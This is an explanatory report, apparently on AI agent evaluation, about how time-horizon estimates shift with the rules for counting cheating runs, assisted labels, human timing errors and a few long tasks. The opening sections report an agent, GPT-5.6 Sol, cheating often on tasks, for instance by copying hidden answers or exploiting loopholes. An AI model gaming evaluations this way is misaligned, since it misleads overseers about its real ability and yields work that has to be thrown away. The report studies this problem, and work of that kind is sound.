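The same runs can produce very different success rates depending on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at a 20-hour task, cheats in four, solves the task honestly in one and fails honestly in one. Its success rate is 1 in 6 if cheating counts as failure, 1 in 2 if the evaluators drop the cheating runs, and 5 in 6 if cheating counts as success. Judged on this task alone, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time would appear to be under 20 hours in the first case, about 20 hours in the second and over 20 hours in the third.

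Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent delivers honest work when it is free to choose its methods. This rule makes sense for an employer who would have to throw away work produced by cheating. But it may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried.

Excluding the runs in which an agent cheated gives its success rate in the remaining runs. That rate would be a fair estimate of its ability to succeed without cheating if it cheated at random. But if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the excluded runs are ones that would otherwise have failed, and the estimated time horizon is too long. Excluding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps to explain an interval that extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

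If cheating counts as success, the measurement shows how often the agent gets a passing score by any means. The hours are then no longer meaningful, because a time label records how long the task takes when done as intended. A person who copied a hidden answer might finish a 20-hour task in ten minutes. The false-pass formula also suggests why this estimate is so high. Once cheating turns about half of the would-be failures into passes, making the tasks longer doesn't bring the success rate below 50%.

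METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest follows METR's usual rule, but any cheating run that the reviewers missed still counts as a success. The other two are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable. METR also believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different rate with the same model.

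Sol's rank among the leading models also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while either of the other figures would put it far ahead of both. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, but METR says that their review did not change its conclusions.

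## What happens to labels when a stronger agent helps a weaker one?

A correct outcome label can still give evaluators very little information. If an agent fails all six runs on a 20-hour task, they can conclude only that its chance of success is probably below about 40%. They can't tell whether it went wrong in the first few minutes or did nearly everything right and broke something at the end. Agents often fail every run of a long task. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, none of the models compared by task length completed any task longer than 163 minutes. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that pass-or-fail verdicts become less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers look for labels on individual steps.

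Evaluators can get some of this information without helping the agent. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) divides each task into subtasks that a program checks, so a failed run still earns a score for how far it got. But a partial score does not give the chance of finishing, which evaluators need to calculate a time horizon. On *OSWorld 2.0*, strong agents earn similar partial scores and differ mainly in how often they turn partial progress into a finished task.

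Alternatively, a stronger agent or a person can help the agent until it sometimes succeeds, but what a success means then depends on the help it received.

| Help given | What a success shows |
|---|---|
| Hints or a plan | The agent can do the task once it has the helper's knowledge |
| A start from a partly finished state | The agent can do the rest from that state |
| A stronger agent completes the work | The stronger agent can finish, perhaps by redoing what it received |
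| A reference solution or demonstration | The agent can follow or reproduce one known route |

### Hints and plans

A few sentences of advice can more than triple an agent's score. *Memphis* (2026) simulates a project to get lamps made. A hint about where to buy parts, who could wire them and what worked well as a stand raised one agent's average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) reports that human hints about strategy raised GPT-4o's average score on a set of hard workplace tasks from 0.24 to 0.83. Both agents had failed largely because they lacked information or a good plan, which their unassisted scores could not show.

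A score achieved with hints also depends on how good the hints are. *Guides That Cause Actions* (2026) tested a small web agent that had to begin each step with a guide chosen by the researchers. Correct guides raised the accuracy of its actions from 42% to 68%, while guides taken from other steps drastically lowered it. An agent that follows a stronger model's plan will therefore repeat the plan's mistakes, which will be labelled as the weaker agent's failures.

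Hints written with hindsight can be unrealistically good. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), correct advice at key decisions raised an agent's success rate on 41 programming tasks from 14.6% to 39.0%. The researchers had found those decisions by studying earlier runs on the same 41 tasks, so the advice covered the places where agents tend to go wrong.

Giving every model the same help does not make the results comparable either. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) tested models controlling a robot, with and without built-in routines for grasping and placing objects. The routines raised the success rates of the six weakest models, by up to 17.6 percentage points, but lowered those of stronger models by hiding failures they could have noticed and corrected. Comparing successive models by their assisted scores could therefore make progress look slower than it is.

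The amount of help an agent needs can itself serve as a label. The training method in *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) takes mathematics problems that a model failed in all 64 attempts, gives the model five increasingly long excerpts of a reference solution, and records the shortest one that leads to at least one correct answer. This separates problems that would otherwise all score zero, but an excerpt's length may not reflect how much it helps, because the first few lines of a solution may contain its only difficult idea.

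### When an expert picks the next step

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to convert help into a probability of unaided success. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain and test this method, called expert best-of-N. At each step the agent proposes several actions, and a program sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert then picks the first one that looks useful. If it is number i on the list, the step contributes a factor of

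1 / (i × (i + 1))

The first proposal counts as 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12. Multiplying the factors for all the steps gives the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone.

The expert method gives estimates that are far too low. It underestimated the agent's success rate on all ten test tasks, and its estimates had little correlation with the real rates. In one task, the agent only had to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it. The agent succeeded in 96% of unaided runs, but the method put its chance at 0.4%, about what eight first choices in a row would give (1/256).

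This happens because even a step the agent would almost never get wrong halves the estimate. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding trivial steps to an easy task can therefore give it the same estimate as a hard one. Long tasks would be affected most, since a task with 100 easy steps would get an estimate of practically zero.

### Starting from a partly finished state

Phuong and colleagues' other proposal, the milestone method, divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. Evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each stage as though it had completed the earlier ones, then multiply its success rates on the stages. If an agent passes each of five stages 40% of the time, its estimated chance of completing the task is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Testing the whole task would produce about one success per 100 runs, whereas ten runs at each stage would produce about four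 successes per stage.

Højmark and colleagues compared such estimates with real success rates on ten tasks, using 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. The estimates were accurate when a run counted as successful only if the agent had passed every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten real rates fell outside the estimates' 97.5% confidence intervals, because agents found routes other than the one the milestones described. On a scavenger hunt through a set of folders, for example, the estimate was 39%, but the agent succeeded 79% of the time.

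The error can go the other way if the prepared state is better than any the agent would reach itself. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) compares two versions of a model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The weaker version was trained to imitate examples, and the stronger one was also trained with reinforcement learning. Starting exactly two actions from success, the weaker version finished 44% of the time from states it had reached itself and 59% of the time from states the stronger version had reached. In a second set of rooms, the figures were 32% and 53%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the weaker version reached only 16 such states in the first set and 19 in the second, and the two versions may have got that far on different tasks.

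A prepared state can also contain hints. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) switched models partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 54.6% of the tasks alone and 65.6% when the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 had started them. When Haiku received the files Opus had edited but no record of its work, it solved 60.9%. Nearly half of the benefit thus came from reading that record.

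The point at which evaluators hand over the task also matters. In the successful handovers to a cheaper model that *AgentBaton* (2026) describes, a working draft existed, somebody had already tested or inspected it, and the remaining work was narrow. A weak agent that finishes the last fifth of a task from such a point may have avoided nearly everything that made the task hard.

An agent may also fail from every prepared state. Phuong and colleagues recorded ten failures at each of four milestones when two early Gemini models tried to implement a research paper. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what such a record can rule out, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of succeeding over 185 attempts.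 If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports that limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent would do no better from states it reached itself, which the milestone runs cannot test.

### Completion by a stronger agent

Evaluators can also let the weak agent work first and have a stronger agent take over. Suppose a weak agent reaches the midpoint of an eight-hour task in 20% of its runs. From there, it finishes 10% of the time, while a stronger agent finishes 70%. If the stronger agent always takes over at the midpoint, 14% of runs succeed (20% × 70%). Without help, the weak agent would succeed in 2% of runs (20% × 10%).

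The 14% measures how often somebody else can successfully finish the weak agent's work. This is useful to an employer who plans to have a better agent or a person finish each job, but it is seven times the weak agent's own success rate of 2%. On a success curve with b = 1, a 14% chance of success on an eight-hour task implies a time horizon of 78 minutes, while 2% implies 10 minutes.

Liu and Qian measured a real case of this kind. Their weaker model reached a state two actions from success in 13.3% of 120 runs. When it took the last two actions itself, 5.8% of all runs succeeded. When the stronger model took them, 12.5% succeeded, more than double the unassisted rate.

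A rescue doesn't show that the weaker agent's work was useful, because the stronger agent may redo it. When Ganz and colleagues had Opus take over from Haiku, 69.2% of the tasks ended in success, compared with 60.7% for Haiku alone. But Opus solved 79.2% of the same tasks when it started from scratch, so on average, starting from Haiku's work lowered its success rate by 10 percentage points.

The label also depends on what the stronger agent sees, so two reasonable procedures would give the same partial work quite different labels. In a second pair of models, GPT-5.6 Sol took over from the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol succeeded on 67.5% of tasks when it received Luna's full record and on 79.7% when it received only the edited files.

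The opposite can happen with other models. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and had three open models take over. All three did better with the full record than with the files alone, and one improved from 34.3% to 49.2%. These models were closer in ability to the agent they replaced, which may be why its notes helped more than they misled.

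KC and Budathoki also tested the code before each takeover and found that 61 of the 181 states already passed. Without this check, a successor that changed nothing would have received credit for completing them. When given the files alone, the three models completed only 14% to 24% of the 110 states that still needed work and had no new faults.

Reliable labels require letting the second agent continue live, which is expensive on long tasks. Scoring it against a recording of the first agent's run would be cheaper, but the second agent soon does something that the recording does not contain. *The Replay Gap* (2026) found that after an early switch, 92% to 97% of later decisions would be scored against a situation that never occurs.

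Giving control back to the weaker agent is a better way to learn about it. In *VH-GPO* (2026), another training method, a stronger model takes over from a point the weaker one has reached and completes the task. The method then looks for the earliest point in that solution from which the weaker model can finish alone, and confirms it with fresh runs. These runs are essential because a model with a 10% chance of finishing from each of ten points will succeed from at least one of them 65% of the time by luck. A confirmed point shows how much of the task the stronger model had to do.

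### Labels for single steps

Labelling by completion became popular in mathematics before researchers applied it to agents. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled each step of a solution without paying people to do it, by having a model continue the solution several times from that step. In the simpler version, a step counted as good if at least one continuation reached the correct answer. With four continuations, these labels agreed with human labels on 86% of 160 steps.

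More continuations eventually made the labels worse, because the model sometimes recovers from a bad step. If it recovers 10% of the time, a bad step has a 34% chance of passing with four continuations and an 81% chance with 16. The other version of the method, which records the share of continuations that succeed, avoids this problem.

Both versions still depend on the model that writes the continuations. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with human ones in *SCAN* and found errors in both directions. A weak model can fail after a correct step, so that the step looks wrong, and a strong model can repair a mistake, so that the faulty step looks correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes the labels as highly sensitive to the model that produces them.

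Ding and colleagues reduce this dependence by dividing a model's success rate from a step by its success rate on the whole problem, and capping the result at 1. If a strong model succeeds 40% of the time from a step and 80% from the beginning, the label is 0.5. A weaker model with rates of 25% and 50% gives the same label. For Haiku's partial work, the label is 69.2/79.2, or 0.87, which shows that Opus would have done better without it. The correction makes labels from different finishers easier to compare, but it does not estimate Haiku's own chance of finishing.

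Chen and colleagues also warn that when developers train agents on step labels and evaluators test them with similar labels, both sets may share the same mistaken idea of progress. An agent can then learn to meet that mistaken standard, and the test will not reveal the mistake.

### Reference solutions and demonstrations

A stronger agent can also solve the task first and leave its solution as a reference. This proves that the task is possible, so evaluators know that repeated failures do not come from a broken task. Evaluators can also take hints or starting points from the solution.

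Using the reference as the standard for success is riskier. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, a forum post on the work by Højmark and colleagues, discusses a method that estimates an agent's success rate from one reference solution. Since a long task usually has many possible solutions, the estimate is only a lower bound and might be many orders of magnitude below the real rate. The method would also give a lower score to an agent that found a better solution than its helper's.

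### AI help for baseliners and annotators

AI can also help baseliners, the people who produce the labels. If it made them four times as fast, timing three successful attempts at a month-long task would take about 250 hours of paid work instead of 1,000. Fewer baseliners would probably give up, so the label would depend less on the unusually quick ones.

But a 167-hour task would now have a label of about 42 hours, the time a person needs with a particular AI system. The time horizon of any agent tested on such tasks would fall by the same factor of four. Evaluators could try to convert the label back by timing some tasks with and without AI, but the speed-up varies a great deal. METR's soft upper limits on its own staff's speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. At those rates, 40 hours of assisted work would correspond to 60 or 520 hours without AI.

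Assisted times also shrink as the assistants improve. Suppose agents' time horizons, measured in unaided human time, double every four months, and so grow eightfold in a year. If better assistants halve the time people need over the same year, and evaluators time the tasks again, the measured horizons grow only fourfold, and the doubling time appears to be six months. Evaluators can avoid this by giving all baseliners the same fixed version of an assistant, though the labels will still be assisted times.

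Help can also change what the baseliner does. If the assistant writes the whole program in ten minutes and the person spends three hours checking it, the label mostly measures checking time. If the person accepts a hidden error that the scoring program also misses, the task gets a short time label even though nobody completed it correctly.

The main benefit for annotators is that they have less to read. A model can summarise a run of several hundred steps and point to the few that look suspicious, as METR's detection models do when they search for cheating. Unlike with an LLM judge, a person still gives the verdict, but they usually see only what the model selected. If the model overlooks an unrequested message in step 212, the annotator will probably miss it too, and the label will still look like an independent human judgement.

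Annotators can easily keep some independence from the model that helps them. *Memphis* labelled the failures in each run by hand and had two models label the same runs without seeing those labels. Annotators can likewise record their own verdict on a sample of runs before they see the model's. They should also read some runs in which the model found no failures, to check whether it missed any.

### What evaluators need to disclose

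An assisted label is usable only if readers can tell whose ability it reflects. A report should name the helper, including the exact model version, and give the helper's success rate on the task from scratch. For example, the 69.2% for the combined work would be misleading without the 79.2% for Opus working from scratch.

It should also state when the help came and how evaluators chose that moment. A takeover after a fixed number of steps is different from one that happens when the agent appears stuck. Results from runs that end before the takeover belong in a separate group, because the agent received no help in them. Ganz and colleagues compare every arrangement on the same tasks, and include only tasks in which a switch took place.

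Evaluators need to describe how much help was given in enough detail for others to reproduce it. For agents, this means giving the text of the hints, the prepared files, the record that the second agent saw, and how many of the final actions each agent took. For human baseliners, it means stating which assistant they used, what they could ask it to do, and how long they and the assistant each worked.

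Finally, evaluators need to run the weak agent without help on some of the same tasks. If it succeeds on 15% of them alone and on 45% with hints, the hints tripled its success rate on those tasks. Readers cannot correct every other assisted result by dividing it by three, because the effect of help varies with the task and the model. The correction is least certain on the long tasks that the agent never completes alone. Evaluators should therefore calculate time horizons from the unassisted verdicts only and report assisted results beside them.

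## How are labels checked, and how far do their errors move the result?

Labels that people produce without a stronger agent's help can still be wrong. Wrong verdicts and wrong times both change the measured time horizon, but wrong times are harder to spot because nobody can look up how long a task should take. Evaluators check time labels in several ways, and each check misses some kinds of error.

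### Repeated timings and second opinions

If three people complete a task in 50, 60 and 400 minutes, the evaluators should find out why the third took so long. That person may have misread the instructions or forgotten to stop the clock. If the evaluators had only the 400-minute timing, they would have no reason to suspect a problem.

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR also used tasks with several successful attempts to estimate how much people's times normally differ. He treated each recorded time as the task's true length (roughly, the average over many such people) multiplied by a random factor. About 80% of attempts were within a factor of three of the true length, so most people would take between 20 minutes and 3 hours on a one-hour task. Averaging three successful attempts reduces the error, and about 80% of labels made this way should be within a factor of 1.8.

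Repeating the timings can't reveal an error that all the baseliners share, such as the time each spends learning unfamiliar code. The times from successful attempts also exclude the people who gave up.

For a task that nobody has timed, evaluators can ask two annotators for independent estimates. A large disagreement often means that the instructions are vague or that one annotator has overlooked part of the work. Agreement is harder to interpret, especially if evaluators report only a correlation. Suppose one annotator puts three tasks at 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another puts them at 3, 6 and 12. Their estimates are perfectly correlated, but the second set would make every time horizon three times as long, so evaluators should also report the typical ratio between the estimates. Even when that ratio is close to one, both estimates may be wrong, because both annotators may have forgotten the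 same thing, such as the time needed to install the software.

### Trial runs

In a trial run, someone works through a task before it enters the suite. This is a good way to find missing files, confusing instructions and scoring programs that reject correct work. It also gives a rough measure of how long the task takes, which can be compared with the label.

Such checks often lead to changes. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it kept 155 of the original tasks and changed the human time for 26 of them, about one in six. But one tester is unlikely to find every loophole an agent finds over many runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

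Agents' results can also point to faulty tasks. If the best agents always fail a task labelled as taking five minutes, the label or the scoring program may be wrong. Evaluators who inspect only surprising failures will correct only the errors that make agents look weak, so they need to inspect surprising successes just as often. They should also change a label only when they find a fault in it, since adjusting labels to fit agents' results would make the measurement circular.

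### Relabelling a sample with more care

Evaluators can label a small set of tasks very carefully and use it to check the other labels. METR has something close to this in the tasks that people completed after a researcher had estimated how long they would take. Barry treated the times people took as the true lengths and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of them. A task estimated at one hour could therefore take 15 minutes or 4 hours.

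Such a comparison can show whether estimates are too long or too short on average, but only if the sample is large enough. With errors of the size Barry found, 25 tasks would determine the average ratio to within a factor of about 1.5, and 100 tasks to within about 1.2. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Even if it had prior estimates for all five, they would determine the ratio only to within a factor of 2.5, which is too imprecise to show whether METR's estimates for the other 26 are typically twice as long as they should be.

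The sample should also be random, which is difficult to arrange. Tasks with both an estimate and a measured time are tasks somebody finished, so they are probably shorter and easier than those with only an estimate. An estimator who does well on three-hour tasks may do badly on 30-hour ones.

### Separating measured and estimated times

Evaluators can also calculate their results twice, once with the measured times and once with the estimates. Suppose an agent passes 45% of the timed tasks labelled four to eight hours, and 70% of the tasks with estimated times in the same range. On a success curve with b = 1, the tasks with estimated times would be as easy for the agent as timed tasks about a third as long. The estimates may be nearly three times too high, or something else may make these tasks easier for AI.

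This comparison needs tasks of both kinds at the same length. METR's revised suite has too few timed tasks above eight hours to calculate a leading model's time horizon from measured times alone. The source of the times can still matter a good deal. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works through a task. On the revised suite, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

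### Two kinds of random error

Some errors will survive every check. Even random ones, which partly cancel out, change the shape of the fitted curve.

If every label were exact, an agent with a time horizon of two hours and b = 1 would pass 80% of the tasks labelled 30 minutes. Now suppose that half of the tasks with any given label really take a quarter of the labelled time, and the other half take four times as long. Half of the tasks labelled 30 minutes would then be 7.5-minute tasks, which the agent passes 94% of the time, and half would be two-hour tasks, which it passes 50% of the time. Its average would be 72%.

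| Time label | Success with exact labels | Success with scattered true times |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 28% |

The curve is flatter, but the 50% time horizon is still two hours. The task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time falls from 30 minutes to about 17.

In this example, the true times scatter around the label, a pattern statisticians call Berkson error. It arises when evaluators give different tasks the same standard time, as METR does when it assigns eight hours to every RE-Bench task. It also arises when an expert's estimates stay close to typical values. The finance professional whose estimates covered a much narrower range than the real times probably made mostly this kind of error.

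Timing people produces the opposite pattern, called classical error, in which the recorded times scatter around the true time. This flattens the curve too, but it also moves the 50% time horizon. Very long tasks are rare in the suite, so a 20-hour label is more likely to belong to a shorter task that got a slow baseliner than to a longer task that got a fast one. The tasks with the longest labels are therefore easier, on average, than tasks that really take that long, and passing them makes an agent look more capable than it is.

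The size of this effect follows from a simple model. Assume that the logarithms of the true times follow a bell curve, and that the errors do too and are equally large for short and long tasks. Let M be the geometric mean of the task lengths, h the agent's true time horizon and H the measured one. Let r be the share of the variation in the logarithms of the labels that comes from real differences between tasks. Then

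H / M = (h / M)^(1/r)

If M is one hour and r is 0.9, an agent with a true time horizon of 8 hours is measured at 10 hours. A true horizon of one hour is measured correctly, and one of 15 minutes is measured at 13 minutes. Random error of this kind exaggerates the gap between weak and strong agents. It also makes the measured doubling time too short, by 10% in this example.

Across METR's whole suite, r is probably above 0.9, because the tasks range from about a second to 30 hours and errors of a factor of two or three are small by comparison. The model is less reassuring for the longest tasks, because their labels are mostly estimates, which are noisier than measured times, and no tasks beyond 30 hours constrain the end of the curve.

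### METR's attempt to remove the noise

Removing the random errors from METR's labels would require timing more people. Barry instead tried simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), in which an analyst adds more random error to the data, measures how the result changes, and extends that pattern backwards to estimate the result without any.

Barry first estimated how much noise the labels already contain. He assumed less for tasks with many successful attempts, more for tasks with only an estimate, and none for the very short SWAA tasks. He then multiplied the labels by random factors, creating 200 altered datasets for each amount of extra noise, and calculated the time horizons again for each dataset. Finally, he fitted the formula

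time horizon with extra noise = observed time horizon × e^(βλ)

Here λ is the amount of extra noise, and λ = 1 means adding as much as the labels are thought to contain already. β is how quickly the time horizon rises as noise increases. Setting λ to −1 in theory removes the original noise, and gives observed time horizon × e^(−β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at the time of the analysis, the correction lowered the 50% time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, a drop of 36%. It raised the 80% time horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The 50% time horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, which makes sense because METR has plenty of tasks of those lengths.

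Barry also applied SIMEX to a version of the calculation that gives all the models the same slope. There, the correction lowered the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The two versions nearly agreed after the correction, which is some evidence that noise explained much of their earlier difference.

The size of the correction is still very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the labels already contain, Opus 4.6's time horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%, depending on which tasks the noise made longer or shorter. He concluded that noise could be inflating the leading models' 50% time horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, but he could not rule out a cut anywhere from 0% to 60%.

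### Why the correction may go too far

SIMEX assumes classical error, in which the labels scatter around the true times. If the true times scatter around the labels instead (Berkson error), the 50% time horizon was not inflated, and the correction makes it too low. This matters most for the leading models, because their results depend heavily on estimated times, which may contain a lot of Berkson error.

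METR could find out which kind of error is more common by comparing estimates with measured times on the tasks that have both. If tasks estimated at one hour take one hour on average, and tasks estimated at eight hours take eight, the error is Berkson error. If the tasks with the longest estimates tend to take less time than estimated, and those with the shortest tend to take more, at least some of the error is classical.

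Barry may also have removed too much noise, if he did not subtract the error in baseliners' times. He measured the error in the estimates by comparing them with those times. With three successful attempts per task, the error in the times would account for about a fifth of the variance he attributed to the estimates.

The estimate for labels with no noise also depends on the formula used to extrapolate. No data exist with less noise than the real labels, so we cannot test which formula is closer to the truth. For Opus 4.6, the fitted formula implies that doubling the noise would raise the time horizon from 12 hours to nearly 19. The same formula gives 7 hours 38 minutes with no noise, while a straight line through the points at 12 and 19 hours would give about 5 hours.

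A cruder test avoids these assumptions. Barry shortened every label above eight hours to eight, reasoning that several tasks almost certainly take at least that long. This lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. So the long time horizons do not come just from a few greatly exaggerated labels. However, the test does not correct errors in shorter labels, such as a two-hour task labelled as six hours, so it does not show how large the total error could be.

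### Systematic error

Systematic errors do not cancel out, but an error that multiplies every recorded time by the same factor, c, does not change the doubling time. It shifts the success curve sideways without changing its shape, so every time horizon is also multiplied by c. On the logarithmic scale used for the trend, this adds log c to every point, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

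An error of this kind does change the date at which models reach a given time horizon. If all the labels are twice as long as they should be, models will reach one month of human work one doubling time later than the chart shows. With a doubling time of four months, a tenfold error shifts the date by about 13 months.

The doubling time changes if the error grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose that a task with a true length of t gets a label of k × t^a, where k and a are constants. If a is greater than 1, the labels exaggerate long tasks more than short ones. An agent with a true time horizon h then has a measured one of

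H = k × h^a

If the true time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. The measured horizon grows by that factor raised to the power a, or 2^(am/d), so it doubles every d/a months. A true doubling time of 7 months would appear to be about 5.8 months with a = 1.2 and 8.75 months with a = 0.8.

Labels must be badly distorted to produce an exponent of 1.2. If one-minute tasks were labelled correctly, a one-hour task would be labelled as 2 hours 16 minutes and a ten-hour task as 36 hours. Rough estimates could plausibly contain errors like these. In the earlier example, a model labels a 10-minute task as 20 minutes and a 40-hour task as 20 hours, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.75.

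Evaluators can't detect such an error from agents' results. Replacing t with k × t^a in the success curve gives the same formula, with H in place of h and a slope of b/a in place of b, so the distorted labels would fit the runs just as well as the true ones. To estimate a, evaluators have to compare labels with accurate working times over a wide range of task lengths, so a trusted sample of only short tasks is not enough.

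A sudden change in the source of the labels can have a similar effect. Suppose the time horizon of the best models appears to rise from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year, a doubling time of 3.3 months, and that tasks near 1 hour are labelled with measured times but tasks near 12 hours are labelled with estimates. If the estimates were 1.5 times too long, the true horizon would have risen to only 8 hours, and the doubling time would be 4 months.

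### The reanalysis of November 2026

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong that tested several of these errors together. It allowed for failed attempts, labels based on only a few timings, and rough estimates for tasks that nobody completed. It then carried the uncertainty through to the time horizons and doubling times. The code, nearly all of it written by AI, is public.

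Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR reported a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, and a 10% change would move that to 118 or 144 days.

Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Claude Opus 4.5's interval on the revised suite ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. If the 14% applies on a logarithmic scale, that interval would widen to roughly 2 hours 35 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes. The increase is modest because the intervals were already very wide. Barry likewise thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

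Counting failed human attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the horizons of the oldest models rose by 28% and those of the newest by 47%, total growth over the whole period would increase by only a fifth of a doubling.

This adjustment goes in the opposite direction to Barry's. Applying both in turn to Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate would give between 10 and 11 hours, close to the original figure. This calculation is crude, because a full analysis would estimate noise and failed attempts together, but it suggests that correcting for only one of them could make the result less accurate.

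A systematic error as big as the typical spread between people had the largest effect, moving time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's baseliners were that much slower or faster than the people they are meant to represent, Opus 4.6's time horizon would really be about 5 or 28 hours, not 12. That difference equals about five months of progress if time horizons double every four months. It matters a lot to anyone who needs to know what a particular model can do today, but much less to someone forecasting several years ahead.

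### Stronger people on harder tasks

If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the labels of long tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias. METR would have had a reason to assign tasks this way, because a weaker baseliner would often fail and METR would have to pay someone else to try again.

If ten-hour tasks were labelled as five hours and ten-minute tasks were labelled correctly, a sixtyfold difference in length would look thirtyfold. Labelled length would then scale as true length to the power 0.83, and a measured doubling time of four months would mean a true one of about 3.3 months.

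If the people timed on the long tasks were unusually skilled, the labels for those tasks would be too short, and the usual checks would miss the error. Three skilled people would agree with one another, a trial run would reveal no fault in the task, and the agents' results would fit the labels as well as they would without the bias. To detect it, an analyst needs to know who made each attempt. If someone who did long tasks also finished short ones in half the usual time, the analyst could estimate that person's speed and adjust the long labels to match. This works only if enough people attempted both short and long tasks.

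## How much does the result depend on the statistical model and on a few long tasks?

Even with perfect labels, a time horizon would depend on the curve that METR fits to the runs and on how many tasks are long enough to challenge the agent. These two factors matter moderately for an agent with a one-hour time horizon, but a lot for the leading models of 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, and two defensible changes to the calculation cut it to under six.

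### When an agent passes most of the long tasks

Saturation is easy to see on most benchmarks. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation shows up as a wider confidence interval.

A run is most informative when its result is hard to predict. If an agent has a time horizon of 12 hours and b is 1, it passes 98% of 15-minute tasks, so another pass at that length adds almost no information about its time horizon. A single 12-hour task provides about as much information as a dozen 15-minute tasks. METR's revised suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours.

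Suppose an agent passes 70% of the 16-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. Its 50% time horizon then lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how steeply the curve continues to fall. With a slope of b = 1 the time horizon is 37 hours, and with b = 0.6 it is 66 hours. The 70% is uncertain too. If it comes from seven passes on ten tasks, the true rate could easily be 40% or 90%, which would mean a time horizon of 11 or 144 hours even if b were known to be 1.

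Claude Opus 4.6 was close to this position. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the confidence interval for its time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than 14 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Lee similarly says that Opus 4.6 is clearly better than earlier models, but that the data can't show how much better, or whether progress had really sped up.

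Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise, but the benefit is short-lived. The long tasks that METR added in January narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Three weeks later, METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart with an interval whose upper end was 5.5 times the estimate, and by May it was warning against any figure above 16 hours.

METR partly fixed this in November 2026 by adding much longer tasks. The suite can now measure recent models at a working week, which is longer than any task in the earlier suite. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so some of the uncertainty now comes from the labels instead of from missing tasks. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their update that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure". If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, even tasks ten times as long would extend a suite's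 useful life by only about 13 months.

### How much one task can matter

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could turn an estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 into 8 or 20 hours. (The 14.5 hours is probably METR's figure from before it corrected an error in March.)

In an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated the time horizons without the suite's public tasks, in case models had seen the answers in training. These tasks make up about 15% of the revised suite and include all five of its RE-Bench tasks, which are eight-hour machine-learning problems. Most time horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

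RE-Bench accounts for nearly all of the drop. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems that, like RE-Bench's, involve making a program faster or more accurate. The scores therefore seem genuine, but a few tasks that happened to suit the model contributed almost five hours of its 12-hour estimate.

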